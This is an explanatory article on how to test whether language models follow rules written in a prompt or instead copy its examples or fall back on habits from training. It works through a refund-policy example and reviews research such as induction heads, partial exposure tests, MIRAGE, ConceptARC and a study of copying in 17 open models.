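# Testing whether language models follow rules in a prompt or copy its examples

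## Why a correct answer may not show that a model followed the rule

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People who use these models seldom retrain them for each task. Instead, they put the task in the model's context, which is everything the model receives at the time of use, including instructions, documents, examples and the question. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the context without any change to the model's parameters.

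Much of a model's context consists of rules, which are general statements that fix the right answer for cases beyond those shown. Written rules on how a model should behave are called specifications. For example, an insurer may paste in its claims handbook, and AI developers publish guidelines for their own models. Specifications often include demonstrations, which are worked examples that show an input with its answer or a task from start to finish.

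Researchers now test models against real policies. In these tests, a model can often reach the right answer by reusing one already in the context, without applying the rule. Because of this copying shortcut, the obvious measure, how often the answers agree with the rules, may not show whether the model followed them.

### A refund policy with three examples

Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service model an invented policy: refund a purchase if the customer paid full price and asks within 21 days of delivery, and refuse every other request. Three demonstrations follow:

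- Headphones, full price, request on day 12: refund.
- Winter coat, full price, request on day 45: refuse.
- Desk lamp, clearance price, request on day 9: refuse.

Then a customer who paid full price for another pair of headphones asks to return them on day 10. The model answers "refund", which is correct. It could have got there from the demonstration, because the request closely resembles the earlier one about headphones. It could have got there from a prior, which is what the model would do by habit from training if the context gave no rule. Suppose its training text contained so many return policies with a 30-day limit that it treats 30 days as normal. Or it could have applied the rule, by checking the price and comparing 10 with 21. Other requests pull these routes apart:

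| Request (all at full price) | Copying the example with the same product | 30-day habit | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, day 10 | refund | refund | refund |
| Headphones, day 38 | refund | refuse | refuse |
| Winter coat, day 6 | refuse | refund | refund |
| Headphones, day 25 | refund | refund | refuse |

The request on day 25 distinguishes a model that follows the rule from one that copies the examples and from one that relies on a 30-day habit. The requests about the coat and the day-38 headphones would also reveal copying, but a model with only the 30-day habit would answer both correctly.

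### How a model copies

Language models do copy from their contexts, and researchers know a good deal about the machinery. Most of these models are transformers, networks whose layers contain many attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head draws information from selected earlier positions, and researchers say that it "attends" to them. The text itself enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose the shop's log contains the entry "K7 refund" and, further down, a new entry that so far consists only of "K7", and treat "K7" as a single token:

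1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token just before it. The position of "refund" now carries a trace of "K7".
2. At the new "K7", the induction head looks for an earlier position with a trace of "K7" and finds "refund".
3. The induction head attends to that position and raises the probability that "refund" comes next.

None of this depends on what "K7" or "refund" means. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of the model LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

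Real refund requests seldom repeat word for word, so literal copying would explain little. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar circuits also match approximately, so that the earlier A need only resemble the present one. The model would then be copying the answer from the most similar example. They suggested that this might explain most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

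Later work narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on tasks specified by ten demonstrations. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the demonstrations show, were left intact. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Induction Heads* that match-and-copy can explain a correct answer only when that answer appears in the context. In the refund case it always does, since the examples include both possible answers.

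*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a subtler kind of lookup in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which labeled sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". At each label's position in the context, the model stores the label and the class of the sentence before it, such as complaint or compliment. When the model reaches a new sentence, later attention heads match its class to the stored ones and copy the corresponding label. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words by their meaning, so rewording a test case may do little to prevent copying. Gao and Gao's prompts contained no written rule, so their results don't show what a model does when a policy comes before the examples. They do make copying a serious possibility wherever the same few labels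 recur.

### The missing premise

Someone who sees the shop's model handle a batch of requests correctly will be inclined to conclude that it follows the refund policy. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The policy requires a certain answer to each of these requests.
2. The model gave those answers.
3. Therefore the model used the policy.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as when a model that copies examples receives only requests like the one on day 10. The argument also needs the premise that no other strategy available to the model leads to the same answers on these requests. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Copying to Composition* that ordinary tests of in-context learning don't satisfy this premise, because reusing a similar demonstration and combining information from across the prompt predict the same output. Their own test uses made-up words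 so that the two strategies predict different outputs.

Nobody can establish the extra premise for every conceivable strategy, because any finite set of answers could come from some other strategy, even if it is only a list of those answers. The premise therefore covers only "available" strategies, meaning those that a trained model might plausibly have. A tester has to exclude these, starting with copying and habit because there is independent evidence for both. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* for social scientists who use models to sort texts into categories. They point out that a correct label may reflect the researcher's written definition, the model's prior associations with the category's name, or the labeled demonstrations.

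How a model reaches correct answers matters when the requests or the policy change. If a shop cuts its refund window to 7 days and forgets to update the examples, a model that copies them will go on refunding headphones on day 10. The method matters little if the policy stays the same and future requests look just like the test requests, because the test score then predicts the future score either way.

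### What a score of 80% can hide

Suppose a test has 100 refund requests. For 80 of them, the nearest demonstration has the answer that the rule requires. The other 20 are diagnostic items, on which copying that demonstration and applying the rule lead to different answers. A model that only copies gets all 80 ordinary requests right and all 20 diagnostic items wrong, so it scores 80%. A model that always applies the rule but makes a mistake on one in five requests of each kind gets 64 ordinary requests and 16 diagnostic items right, so it also scores 80%. Their scores on the diagnostic items, 0 out of 20 and 16 out of 20, show which model is applying the rule.

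If *a* is a model's accuracy on the ordinary items and *d* its accuracy on the diagnostic ones, its total score is 0.8*a* + 0.2*d*. A model with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, which gives the copied answer on half of the diagnostic items, scores 90%, but so does a model with *a* = 0.875 and *d* = 1, which never gives the copied answer on them. The pure copier's total depends only on the share of ordinary items. It would score 95% if 95 of every 100 items were ordinary, and 50% if 50 were.

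Because there are only two possible answers, a model that guesses at random should get about 10 of the 20 diagnostic items right. A score near zero is a sign that something pulls the model toward the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reduces this contrast to sequences of three symbols. For an ordinary sequence x, y, z, the right answer is the last symbol, z. For an "override" sequence a, b, a, the right answer is the middle symbol, b. A model that has learned only to repeat the last symbol gets every ordinary sequence right but scores zero on the override sequences, which is worse than it would do by guessing.

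The 20 diagnostic items are a small sample. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A tester with time to spare should write more diagnostic items before adding ordinary ones. Which items count as diagnostic also depends on how the copier picks the nearest example. The headphones on day 38 are diagnostic if it matches requests by product. If it matches them by number of days, the nearest example is the coat on day 45, so copying gives the right answer and the item is no longer diagnostic.

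Mishra and colleagues measured how well labels can be predicted by copying examples. For each new text, they retrieved the most similar texts that humans had already labeled and added these to the prompt. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, this raised the score of the model Mistral-7B from 0.548 to 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using the language model or any definitions. This recovered 93% of the improvement on those reports, and between 74% and 93% across the two tasks on which retrieval helped substantially. Mistral may have arrived at its labels in some other way, but a method with no access to the rules could have produced most of the gain, so the gain is poor evidence that the model applied them.

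### Random labels and meaningless strings

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 demonstrations of tasks such as judging whether a review is favorable, but replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". They used 26 datasets and models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. For nearly all the models, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and it mostly stayed well above the same models' performance with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly supplied the set of possible labels, a sample of the kind of text to expect, and the format. The models presumably learned the connection between a text and its label in training. Someone who saw only the scores with correct labels could easily have concluded that the examples taught the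 task.

The result holds only in some setups. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a paper of the same year, reports that the effect of correct labels varies with the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label instead of randomizing them. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels, while small models largely kept giving the usual ones. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that the gap between correct and random labels widens as models grow. They distinguish between recognizing a familiar task, which even small models can do, and learning a new mapping from the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight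 demonstrations the same label, which was wrong for the test item, and the accuracy of six models with up to 8 billion parameters dropped to 12% or less.

A toy experiment by Minegishi and colleagues suggests how a model can do well while ignoring which label belongs to which example. They trained a very small transformer to label items. The correct label depended on which of three tasks applied, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. Its accuracy first leveled off at 30–40%, when it ignored the context. It then reached about 75% by attending to the labels in the context without connecting them to their items. It reached 100% only when it connected each item to its label.

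*ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,040 items in 12 tasks that scores exact copying and rule learning separately. In one copying task, the model reads a paragraph containing the string 521351caba13f591, later sees the first half of that string, and has to complete it. The string is meaningless, so the model cannot know the answer from training. The rule tasks use ordinary words, numbers, lists and file formats. In one, the demonstrations rearrange four words in a fixed order, and the model has to do the same with four new words.

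TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, matched LLaMA2-70B at completing strings, with a score of 0.89, but scored only 0.23 on rules about counting, duplicates and relations, compared with 0.59 for the larger model. Models also made errors out of habit. When asked to name a file format, most tended to answer "JSON", which was not among the six permitted labels, and LLaMA-65B scored zero. Newer small models are similarly uneven. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.87 on looking up entries in a dictionary and 0.07 on naming the format.

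ICLEval can thus show that a model can copy and that it can learn a rule. Because it tests these abilities on separate items, it cannot show which one a model used on a task where either would work. Some users of the benchmark also combine the results for the two abilities. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports one average over 290 copying items and 1,750 rule-learning items, so a model that failed every copying item could still score 86%.

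## Generalizing by rule and generalizing by similarity

A test case that matches nothing in the context rules out verbatim copying, but it doesn't show that the model applied a rule. Suppose a customer of the online shop wants to return a keyboard, bought at full price, on day 14. None of the three demonstrations involves a keyboard. A model could still correctly answer "refund" because a keyboard resembles headphones and day 14 is close to day 12, without ever comparing 14 with 21.

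Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned a distinction from the psychology of categories into a test for machine learning. A system that uses rule-based generalization decides a new case by the few features needed to define the category boundary, while one that uses exemplar-based generalization decides it by overall similarity to the examples it has seen, across many or all of their features. For the keyboard, the rule needs only the price and the day, but similarity also depends on the product and anything else the request mentions.

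Verbatim copying is much narrower than exemplar-based generalization. A model that copies verbatim needs a matching earlier entry and returns its answer unchanged. A similarity-based model accepts a loose match, can weigh several examples, and can produce an answer that appears nowhere in the context. If the examples show a shipping fee of $6 for 2 kilograms and $8 for 4 kilograms, a model that averages the nearest examples will predict $7 for 3 kilograms. Giving a new answer to a new question is therefore weak evidence that a model is following a rule.

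### The partial exposure test

Suppose a learner sees a purple circle and a purple diamond, both labeled "fep", and a green diamond labeled "dax". It then has to label a green circle. If A stands for purple, B for green, X for circle and W for diamond, the learner sees AX, AW and BW and has to label BX.

- A learner that looks for a rule notices that purple objects were "fep" in both shapes. Shape therefore doesn't matter, color does, and the green circle is a "dax". This is B's label.
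- A learner that goes by similarity compares the green circle with each example. It shares its shape with AX, a "fep", and its color with BW, a "dax". With one match on each side, the learner should give each label half the time.

AW, the purple diamond, separates rule users from similarity users. A rule user can infer from it that shape is irrelevant. It has nothing in common with the green circle, so it doesn't change a similarity user's judgment of the circle.

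The even split assumes that the learner gives color and shape the same weight. A similarity user that finds color more noticeable might side with the color match 80% of the time, and its answers would then look mostly rule-based. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added two conditions, each of which leaves out one example:

| Condition | Examples | Rule user's answer for the green circle | Similarity user's answer |
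|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | purple circle "fep", green diamond "dax" | depends on the preferred feature | depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | purple diamond "fep", green diamond "dax" | "dax" | "dax" |
| Partial exposure | purple circle "fep", purple diamond "fep", green diamond "dax" | "dax" | even split, if it has no preferred feature |

In the cue conflict condition, color and shape predict the labels equally well, so any lean toward one of them is a feature bias. The zero-shot condition checks that the learner has picked up the color distinction and can carry it over to a new shape. Two subtractions give the measures:

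- feature bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5
- exemplar bias = accuracy in the zero-shot condition − accuracy under partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues validated the second measure, exemplar bias, by applying it to models whose strategy they knew in advance. It was zero for a linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, and high for a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training data.

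They then trained a small neural network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". The network scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and only 30.1% under partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. The extra examples lowered its score, even though the boundary it learned without them would have classified those examples correctly.

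The network scored 30.1% under partial exposure, well below an even split, because it learned the word "film" much more easily than the sentiment. In the control, where the two cues conflicted, it scored 19.7%. Partial exposure therefore helped by about 10 points, an improvement that a comparison with 50% would hide. This moved the network roughly a sixth of the way from pure similarity, at 19.7%, to its score when the rule and similarity agreed, at 84%.

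### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

The review network learned by changing its parameters, also called weights, but a policy in a prompt does not change them. In 2022, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the partial exposure test both on information stored in weights and on information given in context, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stimuli, each made of two strings of numbers that served as its features. They also added examples with a third label, which a model would sometimes pick if it were guessing, but not if it were choosing only between the labels of AX and BW.

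The transformers that saw the examples during training always gave BX the label of B, as a rule user would. The same kind of transformer split its answers between the labels of A and B when the examples were in the context instead. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the other examples to keep the two labels equally frequent. This repetition alone might make a learner that adds up similarities lean toward B, but the pattern was the same without it.

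In the training that taught these transformers to use their context, the item to be classified always belonged to a class that was already in the context with its label. Chan and colleagues regard this training as neutral, since a rule and a comparison with examples both solve the task. But looking up the match was always enough, so nothing pushed the network toward rules. When the researchers instead trained a transformer on partial exposure sequences in which B's label was always correct, it generalized by rule to new sequences. The architecture evidently permits either strategy, and the training data helps determine which one the network uses.

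Chan and colleagues also tested language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, a red triangle was "hib", a blue square was "fep" and a red square was "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. Shape predicts the label in this prompt, so the rule gives "hib". If the red square is "hib" instead, color predicts the label and the rule gives "fep". In the control, which left out the red square, the 70-billion-parameter model tended to go by color. Chan and colleagues therefore measured rule use by how much more often a model followed the predictive feature than it had in the control. By this measure, the largest model was partly rule-based, whichever feature was predictive. The 7-billion-parameter model was less so, and the smallest one generalized almost purely by similarity.

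Chan and colleagues suggested that natural language is full of rule-like structure and that only larger models pick it up. Their experiments with artificial data fit this idea, but they didn't vary the language models' training text. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models trained only to predict text, and published reruns on the models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

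Tests of newer models still need a control. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families ambiguous examples of the cue conflict type. On average, these models generalized by shape rather than color, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model preferred color. The newer models also tended to favor whichever feature the text mentioned first, such as color in "an object that has color red and shape cube." A baseline measured with one model or wording therefore can't be used for another.

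An even split is also a fairly weak contrast with a rule user's 100%. Gray (2026) built a stronger one in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. Small transformers learned to predict the next values of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The pattern 111 therefore gives 1, while the patterns closest to it, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. Predicting from similar patterns gives the wrong answer every time, which Gray proves for several standard methods.

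Gray withheld all direct feedback on one of the eight patterns. The only clue to its value was that a wrong guess caused errors in later predictions, on which the network did get feedback. Two-layer transformers recovered the missing value in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns whose values they had at first failed to recover. So transformers can learn part of a rule that no similar example supports. The experiment concerns training, so it isn't evidence of what a language model does with examples in its prompt.

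### MIRAGE: right answers without the right rule

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models for the rule as well as the answer. They generated rules that transform short lists of digits by adding, copying, swapping or overwriting entries, or by multiplying them by a constant. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. After seeing several examples, usually five, a model had to state the rule in one task and transform a new list in the other. They also presented the same rules as stories about trading goods, as Python functions and as operations on strings of letters.

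| Model and task | Stated the rule correctly | Answered the new case correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lists of three | 41% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5, lists of three | 44% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5, lists of five | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, trading stories, three items | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-4, lists of eight | 46% | 42% |

On lists of three, GPT-4o must have answered at least 27 of every 100 questions correctly without being able to state the rule. This gap between answering correctly and stating the rule is common in the results, but it nearly disappeared for GPT-4o in the trading stories, and on the longest lists GPT-4 stated the rule more often than it answered correctly.

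Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was better at answering new cases than at stating rules only because answers are easier to guess. They altered one example in each prompt so that it broke the rule. Accuracy fell from 50% to 13% at stating rules and from 66% to 15% at answering new cases. Both tasks therefore depended heavily on the examples, and lucky guesses can't explain the original gap between 50% and 66%. Putting a rule into words may still be harder than using it.

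Li and colleagues then varied how close the examples were to the new case. They counted an example as near if each of its numbers was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and as far if every number differed by more than 1. On lists of five, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time with only near examples, 66% with random ones and 49% with only far ones. It also tended to succeed on cases close to one it had already solved. In some settings it solved more than 90% of these nearby cases, but in some it solved only about half of the cases drawn from the full range. Li and colleagues concluded from these results that language models are poor rule-based reasoners and good "neighbor-based" ones.

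One of their illustrations suggests another reading. The nearest example is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], and the new list is [3, 4, 7]. The right answer is [11, 11, 7]. Copying the neighbor's answer gives [10, 10, 7], which is wrong, so the model has to adjust the answer as well as find the neighbor. If all the examples end in 7, the model may have inferred the rule "add 7 to the middle number and write the result twice". This gives the right answer here and the wrong one for [3, 4, 2]. A model with this rule would still be generalizing by rule, but it would state the wrong rule, succeed close to its examples and fail farther away, as GPT-4o often did. This reading is harder to exclude when the examples don't contain enough information to recover the intended rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) calls on test designers to make sure that the examples do contain enough, a condition called identifiability.

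### Rules and similarity in newer models

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) later looked for the same gap with different tasks, using examples that did determine the rule. They tested four open models released in 2024 and early 2025, which labeled new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time. When the researchers labeled new cases using the rules the models had stated, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would have given 50%. So ambiguous examples don't fully explain the gap in MIRAGE, at least for models of that generation.

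Similarity also seems to matter in language itself. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested people and models on invented verbs such as "blorked". The models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, but some extended a new verb to the passive when the context made it easy to compare with a familiar verb such as "drink". This suggests these models relied on similar meanings. People generalized more readily from the form of the sentence.

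Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, give reason to doubt that language models generalize only by similarity. In their task, a learner has to work out from examples what "wudsy" means, which might be "blue or small, but not both". The best earlier account of how people learn such words, a statistical model that combines logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", had far outperformed accounts based on similarity. Loo and colleagues found that language models fit human behavior at least as well, though some of their experiments gave the models further training. Still, a learner that only compared overall resemblance should struggle with "but not both", because a small blue object is excluded even though it resembles the small objects and blue objects that qualify.

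Models that reason at length before answering usually state a rule that accounts for their answer, but often not the one the test's designers intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a colored grid. In over 90% of the cases examined, the output matched the rule the model wrote. OpenAI's o3, working with text and programming tools, solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or unintended, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers could not be classified.

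Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made it harder to succeed with a rule that works only some of the time. They tested recent open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model solved 63% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid in a puzzle wrong, the two figures would be equal. If the best model's successes on each grid were independent, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time. The results lie between these extremes because the models often had something that worked for part of a puzzle, whether a partly correct rule, a correct rule carelessly applied, or a resemblance to the examples.

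None of these studies reruns MIRAGE on the leading models of late 2026, but *OdysseyArena* (2026) tested frontier models from early that year. They acted almost perfectly in its simulated environments when they were given the underlying rules, and did much worse when they had to discover them. Poor results at inferring rules from examples therefore don't imply that a model will fail to follow a written policy.

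### Stretching a rule beyond the range shown

Some rules give a new answer outside the range of the examples, which allows a different test. Suppose a library charges $2 for each day a book is late, and the examples in the prompt go up to 8 days. For a book that is 30 days late, the rule gives $60, while copying the nearest example gives $16. This test works only if the right answer keeps changing beyond the examples. For the shop's refund policy, a request on day 300 is a weak test, because the nearest example, the coat on day 45, already has the right answer.

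In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) applied this test to a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on many small invented languages and published in 2023. In one of these languages, "kiki" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so that "kiki blicket" means three red discs. The network's context contained examples from a new language, and the network had to translate a new phrase. In training, every function word, such as "blicket", produced between 2 and 8 discs.

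The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc up to eight times, though its accuracy fell as the output got longer. It couldn't learn a word for repeating a disc nine times, or for "repeating" it once. Repeating a disc once only requires leaving it as it is, so a memory limit doesn't explain the failure. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without any outputs of length 4, those versions didn't reliably handle that length either, even though their training included both shorter and longer outputs.

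In another condition, the phrase and its translation were already among the examples in the context, so the network only had to copy the translation. It still failed when the length was outside the range of 2 to 8. A network that can copy nine discs but can't produce nine by rule has a problem with the rule, but one that can do neither may have trouble producing nine discs at all. A length test therefore needs a copying control at the same length.

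A different test on the same network avoids this difficulty by keeping the length the same and changing a detail that the rule ignores. The rules of the language treat all colors alike, but for one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the network had to extend the rules to green and 16% when it had to extend them to yellow. The network is small and was built for a single task, so its failures are poor evidence about large language models, but the two controls would work equally well with them.

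### Many rules fit any set of answers

An objection from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein applies to all of these tests. Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, so their past answers can't show which one they were following.

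The same problem applies to the shop's model. It might refund full-price purchases within 21 days until the end of 2027 and refuse everything after that. No set of requests dated 2026 would distinguish this behavior from the real policy. Dasgupta and colleagues write that generalization to unseen cases is "always underdetermined by data".

Rules of this kind also occur in practice. In one ConceptARC puzzle, people gave the color in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 found the values that occurred least often, sorted them by their numerical codes and returned the second smallest. Beger and colleagues report that this rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer to the test. It would fail if someone renumbered the colors.

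The contrast between rules and similarity is not sharp. A learner that generalizes by similarity might learn from the purple circle and the purple diamond to give shape less weight. If that weight falls to zero, it will label the green circle as a rule user would. Some psychologists therefore treat the two kinds of generalization as ends of a continuum, defined by how many features a learner uses. In experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues, Gaussian processes had a lower exemplar bias when they counted more distant examples as similar, although they still worked by similarity. More than one mechanism can therefore produce the pattern of answers that gives a low score.

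A behavioral test can still show which of several named strategies best fits the answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this with sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The paper defines four strategies, which differ in whether the network recalls sequence types from its training or works from the current context alone, and in whether it uses the frequencies of single symbols or of neighboring pairs. Each strategy yields exact predictions that can be compared with the network's. In some conditions, the network first worked from the context, then came to rely on memorized sequence types with more training.

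The same method gives numbers for a partial exposure test. Suppose a model gives B's label on 18 of 20 independent items, and compare two strategies:

- A similarity user with no feature bias gives B's label with probability 0.5 each time, so the probability of this particular series of answers is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095.
- A rule user that slips on one item in ten produces the same series with probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015.

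The answers are almost 1,600 times more probable if the model is the rule user than if it is the unbiased similarity user, which is strong evidence against the similarity user. But they don't count against a rule like "quus" that agrees with the intended rule on all 20 items, because both rules make the answers equally probable. Only an item on which the two rules differ can separate them. For example, adding a request dated 2028 would test the suspicion that the shop's model will stop giving refunds after 2027.

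## Tasks in which the copied answer is wrong

In the refund example, copying gives a wrong answer on only some requests. Researchers who invent the whole task can make copying fail every time. Yang and colleagues did this with small made-up languages, and Minegishi and colleagues did it by keeping the queried item out of the examples. Both designs make copying easy to detect, but a model could still use other shortcuts.

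### Three combinations out of four

In the test by Yang and colleagues, each prompt introduces a language in which a word takes one ending for each of two features, such as size and number. A short version has seven examples:

| Meaning | Word | Word with endings |
|---|---|---|
| small | dap | dap-il |
| big | trum | trum-or |
| one | fen | fen-um |
| many | pab | pab-nak |
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
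| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |

The model then has to write "wug" with the endings for "big" (-or) and "many" (-nak), so the right answer is "wug-or-nak". The closest example is "zud-or-um", and a model that copies that example's endings writes "wug-or-um".

The real prompts have 14 example lines, two of each type, in random order. The words, the endings and their meanings change with every prompt, so a model can't know the answer from training. The layout resembles that of the partial exposure test, which also shows three combinations and asks about the fourth. In that test only one feature determines the label, whereas here both features matter.

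Every line of the prompt is an example rather than a rule, including the lines about single features, which Yang and colleagues call definitions. A model can therefore succeed by copying -or from one line and -nak from another and joining them. A correct answer shows that the model didn't reuse a whole answer, but the model may still have copied the parts.

A model could also succeed without using the question, by choosing -or-nak, the only pair that the examples leave out. Accuracy can't reveal this strategy because the right answer is always the missing pair, but experiments on what the model attends to can, as described below.

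### Measuring the preference for the copy

Let *p*_correct be the probability that a model gives to the complete correct form, and *p*_copied the probability that it gives to the copied one. Yang and colleagues compare them in two ways:

- *m* = log *p*_correct − log *p*_copied
- P(copy) = *p*_copied / (*p*_copied + *p*_correct)

The logarithms are natural, so *m* is measured in nats. When *m* is positive, the correct form is more probable than the copy, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

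If a model gives "wug-or-nak" a probability of .2 and "wug-or-um" a probability of .6, then P(copy) = .6 / (.6 + .2) = .75, and *m* = log(.2/.6), or about −1.1. Either measure can be calculated from the other, because P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^*m*).

Probabilities of .002 and .006 would also give a P(copy) of .75, even though the model would almost always write something else. P(copy) also leaves out copying from the other near neighbor. The example "vok-il-nak" shares the number with the question, and "zud-or-um" shares the size, but only the example that shares the first feature counts as the closest. A model that preferred "wug-il-nak" would be copying too, but P(copy) wouldn't measure that.

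Yang and colleagues therefore report two further measures. Four-choice accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model gives the correct form the highest probability among the four possible combinations, so guessing gives 25%. Exact generation is the share for which the model writes the correct form without being given candidates.

### Results for 17 models

Yang and colleagues ran 320 prompts on each of 17 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Six models had a P(copy) of at least .70 and so favored the copied answer. Eight had a P(copy) of at most .30 and favored the correct one. The other three fell between .49 and .58. Six of the models show the range:

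| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Wrote the correct form | Wrote the copied form | Stopped after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | .91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | .80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | .50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| OLMo-2 13B | .16 | 79% | 33% | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | .09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | .00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

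Model size doesn't explain the grouping. Pythia 12B favors copying, while Qwen3 1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, favors the correct form. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models do seem to copy less, with P(copy) falling from .50 at 0.6 billion parameters to almost zero at 8 billion.

Five of the six models that favor copying belong to Pythia, an older series trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B still favored the copy after about that many tokens but later stopped doing so. Longer training does not always produce this change, since OLMoE, another open model, was still below chance after 5 trillion tokens.

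The ranking of the models held when the researchers replaced the endings with arbitrary codes. It also largely held with real nouns from Southern Quechua, provided that the researchers fed each suffix to the model as a separate token. In ordinary Quechua spelling, where the end of a noun and its suffix often merge into one token, eight of ten models ranked the correct form first on only 1% to 10% of prompts. Even Qwen3 8B did so on only 42%. A model can therefore fail such a test because of how its tokenizer splits the text, even if it can combine the same endings when they are separate tokens.

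### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

To find out what the models relied on, Yang and colleagues left the prompt intact but stopped the position where the answer begins from attending to selected tokens. They blocked attention to either the conflicting ending -um in the closest example or the word "many" in the question, which distinguishes the correct form from the copy.

In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the conflicting ending moved *m* from −2.1 to +2.6. The copied form was about eight times as probable as the correct one before blocking, and the correct form was about 13 times as probable as the copied one afterwards. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the requested value moved *m* from +8.9 to −1.5, so the correct form went from much more probable than the copied one to less probable. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either group.

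The conflicting ending influenced the Pythia models about twice as much as the requested value did. In the models that favored the correct form, the requested value had several times as much influence as the ending. This counts against the strategy of choosing the missing pair, since a model using that strategy wouldn't need the word "many".

Deleting the closest example had a similar effect on the copiers. In Pythia 1.4B, it raised *m* from −2.1 to about +1.1. The same model can therefore look like a copier or a rule user depending on whether the prompt includes one particular example. So a test result for a company's policy prompt applies to the model together with the examples in that prompt.

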